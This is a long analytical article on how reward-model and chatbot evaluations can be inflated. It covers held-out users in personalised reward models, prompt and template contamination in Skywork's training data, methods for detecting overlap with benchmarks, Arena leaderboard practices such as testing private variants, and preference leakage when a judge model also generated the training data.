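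In Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the replies, the users were the second most important predictor. The effect came mainly from people with at most a secondary education, whose choices the reward model predicted much worse when they were held out. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in their English or their topics, but nearly all of the less educated users had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at people like them. They concluded that the reward model was picking up a quirk of how the dataset was built.

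The evidence doesn't show whether the problem is related to the second wave itself or to education, because the two groups overlap almost completely. About 13% of users came from the second wave, and almost all of them had at most a secondary education. The second wave may have been recruited or briefed differently, or less educated users may want something different from a chatbot. The latter would be more troubling for a company that claims to serve everybody. In either case, an average over new users would hide the problem because this group is so small.

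When the reward model judged pairs from people it had not trained on, it relied heavily on simple rules, such as preferring the longer or more complex reply and the one that did what the user asked. It had to memorize the cases where someone preferred a short reply or a refusal.

The study's reward models were small, with 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted only about 2% of that number. A smaller check with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results, but commercial reward models can be much larger. Five held-out runs per pair also give a noisy estimate. The links between features and memorization are associations, since nobody changed a feature to see whether memorization changed.

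Counterfactual memorization compares pairs the model trained on with pairs from people whose data it never saw, but measuring the inflation gap requires new pairs from people whose other pairs were in the training data. All 25 trainings kept each user's records together, so none tested the model on such pairs, and they can't show how many points a random split would have added.

### Known and new users of personalised models

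Researchers who build personalised reward models have a practical reason to report results for known and new users separately. A personalised model tries to score replies as a particular user would, instead of using one scale for everyone.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) models user i's score for a reply y to a prompt x as wᵢ · R(x, y). R(x, y) is a list of scores on several scales that all users share, and wᵢ lists the weight that user i puts on each scale. Someone who cares mostly about brevity would put most weight on whichever scale rewards it. Training on known users fits both the scales and the weights. For a new user, the scales stay fixed and the weights are fitted to a few of that user's choices.

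Bose and colleagues divided 1,286 PRISM participants into equal groups of known and new users, trained on half of each known user's conversations, and tested on conversations the model had not seen. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) repeats this design with almost the same participants and adds Meta Reward Modeling, a method that looks for starting weights that a single small adjustment can fit to a new person. Both studies averaged their results over 20 random divisions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

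| Reward model | Bose and colleagues: known | New | *One Adapts to Any*: known | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PRISM training | 58.8 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| One scale for everyone | 64.0 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| VPL (turns a user's past choices into a code) | 64.6 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 64.0 |
| PAL (treats each user as a mix of typical users) | 70.8 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 61.4 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
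| Meta Reward Modeling | – | – | 64.8 | 64.9 |

In the figures from Bose and colleagues, PAL gained 12 points over the starting model on known users and less than 2 on new ones. It appears to have learned the preferences of its known users and little else. Anyone who tested it only on known users would have rated it level with LoRe.

Some of the gap, however, existed before training. The starting model had trained on neither group but did 1.5 points better on the known users, so those users must have been slightly easier to predict. Subtracting 1.5 points leaves a gap of about 10 points for PAL, 5 for VPL and 1.5 for the ordinary reward model with one scale. Running an untrained baseline takes little compute, and without it the ordinary model's gap would have looked twice as large.

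*One Adapts to Any* reports practically no accuracy gap between training users and new users for any method. LoRe's accuracy on new users also differs between the studies, at 71% in one and 63% in the other. Bose and colleagues ran PAL and VPL with their original settings, while *One Adapts to Any* used held-out data to decide how long to train, which could stop a model before it memorized its users. That might explain why PAL's gap nearly disappeared, but it doesn't explain LoRe's 8-point difference. Until somebody reconciles the results, the PRISM evidence is compatible with a gap of 0 to 3 points for an ordinary reward model and 0 to about 10 points for a personalized one.

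Both studies also used a set of summaries of Reddit posts, with 20 known and 20 new annotators. The ordinary reward model scored the same on both groups, 60.0% in one study and 67.8% in the other, with 100 training comparisons per known annotator. So even a very small group of annotators need not cause inflation. These annotators had not written the posts, which fits the idea that a source must leave a trace in the text. But the reward models also had limited ability to detect a trace, because both studies kept the underlying language model fixed and trained only a small addition to it. A company that retrains the whole model might get a different result.

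These tests also use "new" in a special sense, because the personalised methods see several choices from each new user before making any predictions, about four per person in the PRISM experiments of Bose and colleagues. Only the starting model and the ordinary reward model make predictions without having seen any of the user's choices.

Averages over users also hide variation between them. *One Adapts to Any* reports that its method got only 38% of pairs right for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users, among both known and new users. That is worse than guessing, but much of the shortfall may be due to chance. If the model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, and each user had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. Testing whether a reward model really fails certain people would require many more choices from each of them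 than PRISM contains.

### Replies that give people nothing to disagree about

A small gap may also reflect which replies people were given to choose from. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and had them choose between replies written to express different values, such as a religious and a secular response to someone in mourning. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

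If two replies don't differ in anything that people disagree about, an annotator's choice between them reveals no personal taste. A reward model trained on one group's choices will then predict another group's fairly well, even if the groups would disagree about more varied replies. PRISM seems to have this weakness. Zhang and colleagues relabelled its replies to favour one set of values at a time, and standard training methods still failed to steer a model towards those values. With more varied replies to the same prompts, the trained models beat the original ones roughly 70 to 90% of the time. A near-zero accuracy gap on PRISM between people the model has learned from and people it hasn't is therefore poor evidence that people want the same things.

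Another drawback of PRISM is that its design prevents users from having prompts in common, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Holding out a participant therefore also holds out that person's prompts, so any fall in accuracy could come from the new person, the new wording, or both.

Community Alignment is a better dataset for measuring the effect of testing on new people. Its replies come from a language model prompted to produce sets that represent diverse values, and at least ten annotators judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts. A researcher could hold out some annotators while keeping the prompts the same, or hold out some prompts while keeping the annotators the same.

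Some benchmarks create varied preferences without recruiting varied people. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used language models to write four replies in different styles to each request, and then to rewrite the request so that only one of the four would suit it. The best of 24 reward models picked the right reply 49% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Reward models are therefore bad at following a preference even when the prompt makes it clear. The benchmark doesn't measure how well they predict a real person who has not explained what they want, which is the usual situation.

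### When known users are the right test

An assistant that remembers each customer's past choices, or one meant only for the employees who labelled its data, should be tested on new conversations with known users. Testing it on held-out users instead could make a useful product look bad. If PAL's 70.8% on known PRISM users is sound, those users would benefit from it even if it serves everyone else poorly.

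Test conversations should be later than training ones. Bose and colleagues and *One Adapts to Any* split each person's conversations without regard to date, so a model could be trained on a choice made in June and tested on one made in May. This is harmless if people's preferences stay fixed, an assumption *One Adapts to Any* lists as a limitation. But someone learning to program may want long explanations in the first month and only code by the sixth.

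The known-user score also applies only to customers with a similar amount of history to those tested. For a new customer who has rated five replies, the relevant figure is the new-user accuracy that Bose and colleagues report. For a visitor who has rated none, it is the assistant's accuracy before it has any data about them, which neither study reports for most of the methods in the table. The same distinction applies to voters on public leaderboards, and to medical devices that follow one patient for years but must also work on a new patient's first day.

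## How much do familiar prompts and templates add to reward-model scores?

Many reward-model benchmarks reuse questions that have been public for years, and preference datasets take prompts from the same sources. A reward model can therefore train on a test prompt even when different teams built the training set and the test, and different annotators labeled them. The two sometimes share a whole prompt and sometimes only the fixed wording around it.

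### Repeated prompts in Skywork's data

In September 2024 the Chinese company Skywork AI released about 82,000 preference pairs and two reward models trained on them. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench with 93.8%, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward*. About a third of the pairs came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset with prompts generated by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Magpie method gives a chat model only the opening of an empty conversation, and the model generates a request that a user might type. The model is given no test questions, so the method seems an unlikely source of them.

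Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's developers, nevertheless found many training prompts that overlap with RewardBench prompts. He described the search in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, posted on GitHub under the username natolambert. His script removes punctuation, capitalization and one-letter words, then lists every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words (an n-gram) in each prompt. It flags any training prompt that shares at least one run with a RewardBench prompt.

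It also gives each pair of prompts an overlap score, roughly the number of runs they share. A shared passage of k words contains 7k − 63 such runs if k is at least 13. One match, a request to act as a novelist, scored 350, equivalent to 59 identical words in a row. The top match scored 2,128, equivalent to 313 words. These are almost certainly copies of entire prompts. But a single shared run of seven words scores 1 and counts as a match, so the totals include both copies and much weaker resemblances.

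Of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, 673 had a match, and 530 of those were maths or coding problems. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts and that the model reproduced them when asked to invent new ones. In the other direction, some RewardBench prompts originally came from Alpaca, a popular training set.

Skywork then deleted the matching prompts from Magpie Ultra, but not from the rest of its data.

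| | Original set | Filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts that match a RewardBench prompt | 5,402 | 445 |
| RewardBench prompts with a match in training | 673 | 460 |

The filter removed 92% of the matching training prompts but eliminated every match for only 32% of the affected test prompts. A test prompt still counts as affected if even one match remains, and the other parts of the dataset still contained matches for 460 test prompts.

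Liu and colleagues retrained both reward models on the filtered set. The table gives their RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

| Category | 8B, original | 8B, filtered | 27B, original | 27B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

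If familiar prompts had inflated the scores, filtering should have lowered them most in reasoning, the category with the maths and coding problems. Reasoning scores rose instead. Liu and colleagues also deleted every remaining match, and the results hardly changed. The rises of about half a point come from comparing single training runs and are too small to show that filtering helped, but a large inflation would have been visible.

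The same models' results on RewardBench 2 are also evidence against inflation. Malik and colleagues found that the original versions scored slightly higher than the filtered ones on its mostly new prompts, by 75.8% to 75.3% for the larger model and 73.1% to 71.7% for the smaller. Inflation would have put the original versions ahead on the old benchmark and removed that lead on the new one.

The overlap probably had so little effect because only the prompts overlapped, not the replies that a model has to rank. In Magpie Ultra, Llama wrote its own replies to the prompts and another reward model ranked them, so the training labels carried little information about RewardBench's pairs. The labels could still have taught a model the answers to some maths problems, which makes it more informative that the reasoning score did not fall.

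Other datasets overlapped more with RewardBench but led to lower scores. Preference 700K, a larger public collection, matched 800 RewardBench prompts, yet the same two base models scored 86.9% and 88.1% when trained on it.

Choosing the training data had a much larger effect than deleting matches. When Liu and colleagues narrowed their set to 66,000 pairs and then added 20,000 chosen from data they earlier discarded, the scores reached 95.5% and 96.8%. They didn't release these models, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gains were real or came from overfitting. Keeping whichever selection of training data scores best on a benchmark can inflate the score even if the two share no prompts, and a search for repeated text won't detect this.

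### TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is a preference dataset in which GPT-4 scored replies from several language models. Its prompts include questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and from FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises. A model trained on UltraFeedback and then tested on TruthfulQA was already trained on questions from the test, with feedback about which replies were better.

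This overlap is more worrying than Skywork's because the feedback and the test reward nearly the same thing. If GPT-4 scored the truthful reply higher, training made that reply more likely, and the test then checks for it. A rise on TruthfulQA after such training may reflect greater truthfulness, familiarity with the questions, or both, so the score is poor evidence of how truthful the model will be on new questions.

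The way to measure the inflation is to train once with the TruthfulQA questions and once without them, keeping the amount of data equal. A method from Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, could make a rough version of this cheap. They divided UltraFeedback into nine sources according to where the prompts came from and trained one model on each. They then estimated how a model trained on any set S of these sources would score a fixed reply y to a prompt x:

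log π_S(y|x) ≈ log π₀(y|x) + Σ [log πᵢ(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)] + a constant for that prompt,

where π₀ is the starting model, πᵢ is the model trained on source i, and the sum runs over the sources in S. The constant doesn't affect which reply ranks higher. Leaving the TruthfulQA questions out of the sum would thus estimate how a model that had never trained on them would rank the test's fixed answer options. In the tests by Tamine and colleagues, the approximation differed from real training by at most twice as much as two repeats of the same training differed from each other. They used it to find which sources most improved the scores given by three reward models, which is a different question.

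Removing the TruthfulQA questions would still leave FalseQA, which trains a similar skill. Training on FalseQA is fair if the claim is about the kinds of false beliefs and false premises in these two sets, but it counts as leakage if the claim is about truthfulness in general.

### An instruction that shouldn't matter

Skywork's second series of reward models may involve a subtler overlap. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained seven models on the best 26 million. They trained an eighth, the flagship, on the same 26 million plus pairs from the discarded 14 million with the labels reversed. The flagship has only 8 billion parameters, but it set records on all seven benchmarks they used to compare reward models.

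JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify which of two replies to a difficult question is correct. The flagship reward model scored 83.4%, close to OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest setting, even though a reward model produces its score in one step without working through the problem. Zhilin Wang, who had led work on a different preference dataset, found the result hard to believe.

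Skywork hadn't released the data, so Wang (2025) devised an indirect test in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. All 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with the same instruction to write the chosen answer's letter five times, such as KKKKK. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the five-letter strings from the replies. Each reply still stated its answer, so a reward model that judged the content should have scored about the same. The last column of the table is calculated from Wang's figures, taking 50% as the score for guessing.

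| Reward model | Original (%) | Edited (%) | Drop (points) | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 flagship (Llama 3.1 8B) | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 | 45% |
| V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 | 19% |
| V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 | 30% |
| 2024, original data (Llama 3.1 8B) | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 | 65% |
| 2024, filtered data (Llama 3.1 8B) | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 60% |

Wang concluded that the flagship was substantially more overfitted to this template than its siblings, while acknowledging that the test was imperfect.

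The sample is so small that each question is worth 0.65 points, so the flagship got 21 fewer questions right and the others 7 to 9 fewer. These are net losses, and Wang doesn't report how many questions each model newly got right. If no model gained any, the flagship's extra loss is 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, treating the models as independent. If each model gained five questions and lost five more, the extra loss is only 1.8 to 2.1 standard errors. It is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

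Something other than a familiar template could also explain the drops. All five models scored lower after the edit, including the two from 2024. Skywork had published the data for the original 2024 model before JudgeBench came out, so that model's drop can't come from training on JudgeBench's questions. The edit must have made the task harder. The 2024 models lost a larger share of their lead over guessing than the flagship did, but their leads were only about 13 to 15 questions.

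The five-letter string may simply be a useful cue. These reward models calculate their score from the last token of a reply, and the string puts the answer close to that token. A model that uses the cue well will perform worse without it, even if it never trained on the template. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a study of how altered inputs affect reward models, also found that restyling the replies significantly harmed the performance of 8-billion-parameter Skywork models from both generations, so some drop after any edit to the replies is normal.

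The most informative comparison is between the flagship and the other V2 model built on Llama, because they share a base model and 26 million training pairs. The flagship led by nine questions before the edit and trailed by five after it. Any benefit from its additional training pairs on these questions therefore seems to have depended on the instruction or the string. A better test would replace the instruction with an unfamiliar one that does the same job, such as asking for the answer between two asterisks, and change the replies to match. The flagship's score should recover if it only needed a clear statement of the answer, but stay low if it had learned the template.

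Liu and colleagues describe a search that should have caught exact copies of the instruction. They removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with the opening prompt of a benchmark conversation, and the sentence about duplicating the letter has 15 words. But when they checked the flagged samples by hand, they classed about 23% as false positives. They also did a wider search that looked for shared runs of 5 to 13 words and covered the replies as well, then used a language model to filter out matches that were only common phrases. No cases of contamination remained after this filtering.

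The search was for copies of test questions, so it would dismiss a match in which the standard instruction was attached to a different question. Its clean result is therefore compatible with Wang's suspicion about the template. Only counting how often the instruction and its variants appear in the training data would settle the matter, and outsiders can't do that without the data.

Even if Wang is right, template familiarity would explain only part of one model's score on one set of questions, and the V2 models also do well on other tests. Liu and colleagues trained the same language model separately with several reward models. It averaged 40.9 on four chatbot tests when trained with the Llama-based V2 model, without the additional pairs, and 31.6 when trained with that model's 2024 predecessor. The same V2 model scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with 82.1% for the best earlier model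 in their comparison, which has 72 billion parameters.

### New prompts and a harder test

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 largely to avoid familiar prompts. They started with unreleased requests that people had typed to chatbots, collected by the WildChat project. They used classifiers to sort the requests by quality and topic, then checked them by hand. They also searched for overlap with 20 widely used tests of language models and found none. This left about 3,000 prompts, which further manual checks cut to fewer than 1,900. These unreleased requests make up roughly 70% of the final benchmark. The team adapted most of the rest from an earlier safety test and wrote the remainder.

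Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues changed the format and the tasks as well as the prompts, so we can't tell from the drop how much familiar prompts alone had added to scores.

The format alone should lower scores considerably, because a model must now rank the right reply above three wrong ones. Skywork's original 27-billion-parameter model won 93.8% of its comparisons on the old benchmark. If it won each of three independent comparisons at that rate, it would win all three 0.938³ = 82.5% of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, since they all use the right reply's score. Allowing for this, and assuming normally distributed scores, gives about 86%. The model scored 75.8%. On this rough calculation, the format accounts for 8 to 11 of the 18 points it lost, which leaves 7 to 10 for new prompts and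 new tasks together.

The results by domain suggest that the tasks matter more than the prompts. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of Skywork's two original 2024 models.

| Domain | Source of prompts | 27B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | Unreleased requests | 93.2 | 96.2 |
| Factuality | Unreleased requests | 73.7 | 69.9 |
| Maths | Unreleased requests | 70.5 | 62.8 |
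| Precise instructions | Unreleased requests, with a constraint added | 40.3 | 42.5 |
| Safety | Earlier public test | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Ties (several right answers) | Written by the team | 82.6 | 74.1 |

Focus comes closest to a controlled comparison. Like Chat Hard in the old benchmark, it uses wrong replies that answer a slightly different request, but it has new prompts and three wrong replies per prompt. The two models had scored 91.4% and 87.3% on Chat Hard, and they scored higher on Focus despite the unfamiliar prompts and harder format. The wrong replies in Focus may be easier to spot, which would hide some loss from the new prompts. Still, these scores are hard to reconcile with a large penalty for new prompts alone.

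The models scored lowest on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, which the old benchmark didn't test. Without that domain, the larger model would average 82.8%.

The filter against existing tests did not cause the fall either. Malik and colleagues compared two different benchmarks rather than filtered and unfiltered versions of the same one. Their filter also checked for overlap with tests of language models, not with the preference data used to train reward models. The argument that the prompts were unseen depends on their not having been public, so it became weaker once the benchmark was released.

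Some indirect evidence suggests that developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. Scores on the two versions agreed less closely for outside models than for those that Malik and colleagues trained. Malik and colleagues suggest that the outside models may have become specialised to the first version. A researcher could isolate the effect of new prompts by writing fresh prompts for the old tasks, keeping the two-reply format, and having the same models generate the replies.

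### How MinHash and embedding checks work

An n-gram search finds only exact wording. Wang points out that a developer can defeat it by paraphrasing a question, shuffling the options or writing "a." instead of "A)". Two other methods can find matches even when the text has been changed.

MinHash estimates how much of their content two texts share. The developer breaks each prompt into a set of short pieces, such as runs of a few words. A hash function turns every piece into an arbitrary but repeatable number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each prompt. It repeats this with many hash functions. The proportion of these minimum values that agree between two prompts estimates their Jaccard similarity,

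J(A, B) = (pieces in both A and B) / (pieces in A or B or both).

The estimate works because every piece in the combined set is equally likely to receive the smallest number, and the two prompts' minimum values match when that piece belongs to both. To avoid comparing millions of pairs, the program first groups prompts that share some block of values, then compares prompts only within each group.

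In *BridgeAlign*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 210,000 synthetic preference records on the humanities and social sciences for overlap with benchmarks. They used MinHash with 128 hash functions and a similarity threshold of 0.7, where the standard error of the similarity estimate is about 0.04, and also searched for shared runs of 13 words. Both methods found 0.00% overlap with nine of their 17 benchmarks, one for each ability they tested. They write that the exact matching of 13-word runs also ensured the absence of paraphrases, but it can't rule them out. MinHash finds light rewording but can miss a thorough paraphrase, which may share almost no wording with the original.

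A similarity threshold of 0.7 also misses most templates. Suppose two prompts have 100 pieces each, and 30 of those pieces come from an instruction they share. Their similarity is 30/170, or 0.18, well below the threshold. Two prompts of equal length would reach 0.7 only if the shared wording made up 82% of each.

Embedding checks compare meaning instead of wording. A separate model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The developer calculates the cosine similarity between lists a and b,

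cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|),

and inspects the pairs above some threshold. This can match "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" with "What's the best way to put an edge on a chef's knife?", which have no two consecutive words in common. But a question about sharpening scissors may score nearly as high. A strict threshold misses paraphrases, while a loose one flags many different questions on the same topic, which the developer will usually decide to keep.

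### What a clean result leaves out

None of these methods can detect a shared annotator. That matters for Skywork-Reward-V2, because Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 people verify preference pairs for it.

The methods also miss similarity that developers introduce deliberately. Skywork's team found human-verified validation pairs that the reward model misjudged or judged with little confidence, and added up to eight similar pairs to the training data for each one. They then chose the version of the model that was most accurate on the verified pairs. This is a sensible way to correct weaknesses, but it makes the training data resemble the validation data in topic and type of request, so validation accuracy probably overstates how well the model does on other topics. The same problem affects tests of harmlessness.

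These checks also don't account for who wrote each reply. In one experiment by Peng and colleagues, every preferred reply was a web document, which they assumed a person had written, and every rejected reply came from a language model. The training loss fell quickly, which they attribute to superficial signs of where each text came from. The model's average score on their benchmarks fell slightly, from 60.7 before training to 60.4 after. It would probably have scored very well on a held-out test from the same data, because the same signs would have identified the preferred replies there too.

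Liu and colleagues' comparison of about 40 public datasets contains a similar hint. They trained the same kind of reward model on each dataset. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes had the highest accuracy, 69.4%, on a test made from Arena votes, but it scored below average across all seven benchmarks.

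## What happens to win rates when the voters or the judge also shaped the training?

Skywork's reward model trained on Arena votes predicted other Arena votes well but did worse elsewhere. A chatbot can specialise in the same way if its developer trains it on data from the people or the judge model that will later compare its replies. Its win rate will then partly measure how well it has learned their preferences. The best-documented case with human voters is Arena, a site first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.

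### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A plain average of wins would favour models that had faced weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula. Reward models use the same formula, but Arena fits one score per model instead of one per reply. It converts the scores to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 10-point lead means an expected win rate of 51.4% and a 100-point lead means 64%.

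The formula can rank two models that have never been compared directly, provided that other battles connect them and conditions stay the same. But conditions on Arena have changed. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site. Singh and colleagues simulated such a change with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Retiring D before the second task became common changed the final ranking. By their count, Arena had silently retired 205 of its 243 public models, and a retired model's battles show how much it appealed to voters in an earlier period.

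### Who receives the voters' prompts

Researchers at Cohere led the audit. The company enters its own models on Arena and suspected that they appeared too rarely. The researchers combined records of 2 million battles and traced how much data each developer could collect.

A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt that users send to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from that model's battles. Developers that enter more models also collect more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate from the shares of battles that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together accounted for 8.9%.

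Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% and that the audit had left out models such as Llama, whose weights are public. The audit lists these open-weight models separately, at 29.7%, which brings its total for open models to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Past prompts are useful to a developer partly because some of them recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025 and found that removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the total by about 20%. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% when near-copies are included.

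LMArena has argued that models can't memorize its test, which is largely right because there is no answer key and voters judge a new reply each time. Exact repeats of old prompts also couldn't raise a score much. If 7% of a month's prompts were repeats and a model won every battle on them instead of half, its win rate would rise by 3.5 percentage points, or about 25 points on Arena's scale. A model could gain more by learning what Arena users ask about and which style they reward.

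### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues tested this by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of data from Arena battles. The rest of the data was Cohere's own mixture of instructions, maths, code and multilingual text. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

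| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, and MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena.

The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, but MMLU is a poor test of whether it helps elsewhere, because practice at answering chat requests is unlikely to improve a model's recall of chemistry. The Arena data may have taught the model to hold a conversation, which would benefit users of any chatbot, or it may have taught the model what Arena's users prefer. The experiment did not include open-ended requests from a different group of users, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

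Arena raised a different objection, that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and a judge model instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena's own rankings. But a correlation across many existing models doesn't guarantee that human voters will share GPT-4o's preference for a model trained in one particular way. The 26-point rise is an estimate of how much training on Arena data raises Arena-Hard scores, and the effect of that training on human votes remains unmeasured.

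### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also raise its score without training on any Arena data, by entering several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models on Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly answered that the confidence intervals, about 20 points either way, overlap, but a developer who may withdraw the lower score still benefits from this noise.

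The audit and Arena disagree about the size of the benefit. The audit's summary gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but its main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena points out that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for how much luck alone can raise a score. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the top score among 50 identical models would be 14 points too high on average. But real variants are not identical. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so one of them probably appealed more to Arena's voters.

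As Arena says, new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. They don't remove the part that comes from a real difference in appeal or from what a model has learned from Arena data, because the new votes come from the same kind of people with the same kind of prompts. Leakage through the voters shows up only when a different kind of voter is used.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one of its models, Maverick, took second place on Arena behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement credited the score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. When the programmer Simon Willison wrote *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, he at first missed this detail.

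Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the model's replies in these battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". Arena then tested the released version, which by 11 April ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AIChief (2025), citing TechCrunch.

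This episode doesn't establish leakage. Meta could have learned that voters like emoticons from its private variants, from Arena data or from general experience, and the published battles don't show which. Voters did prefer the experimental version, but its score misled readers because they applied it to a different model. The fall in rank suggests how much a leaderboard position can depend on tuning a model to the leaderboard's voters, since the two versions shared a name and, presumably, most of their abilities.

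Arena has since tightened its rules. Its April 2026 policy requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test before release is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena treats pre-release scores as preliminary at first.

The rules on variants and data changed less. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had announced preview testing in March 2024, so Arena is right that the practice was public. But in its reply to the audit, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which implies that the earlier policy didn't say so. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later added that statement and let developers of unreleased models receive up to 20% of the votes. Arena still tells users that it shares their conversations with model providers. The current rules therefore prevent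 a repeat of the Maverick mismatch, but they allow training on the voters' data.

### When fitting the voters is a real gain

The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models fit the preferences of millions of people.

If a claim is about Arena's users, training on their past requests isn't leakage. Those users will keep asking similar questions, some repeated word for word, and a model that has learned what they like will serve them better.

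The defence fails when a developer presents the score as evidence that the model is helpful to everybody. Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes many long documents. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of 33,000 released Arena conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A law firm that needs summaries of long contracts learns little from a model's high rank among these users, and even less if the model was tuned to their preferences.

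Win rates also fail as a comparison between developers when one has more data from the evaluation. If one company has ten times as many Arena prompts to train on as another, its lead may come from the prompts and not from better methods. The second company's model might work equally well for a hospital whose patients neither company has data on.

### When the judge model also wrote the training data

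Many developers train a smaller model (the student) on replies written by a stronger one (the generator), then ask a strong model to judge the result. If the generator is also the judge, the student has learned to write in a style that its judge may favour. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem. It can occur even when the training and test prompts are completely different, in which case a search for repeated text would not detect it.

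When a judge favours its own replies, the bias is simpler and is often called self-preference. Here the judge favours another model that learned from it. Outsiders can easily see when GPT-4o is judging GPT-4o, but they seldom know whose replies a company used for training.

Li and colleagues study three relations between generator and judge. They may be the same model. One may have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output. Or they may belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and share much of their design and training data.

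For the main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then trained a separate copy of each student model, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the replies it is given. They used versions of the students without instruction training, since that training might already have contained other models' replies. The trained students answered two sets of test prompts, the 500 in Arena-Hard and the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three models that had written the training answers judged the students' answers in pairs.

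The preference leakage score for generators i and j is

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)].

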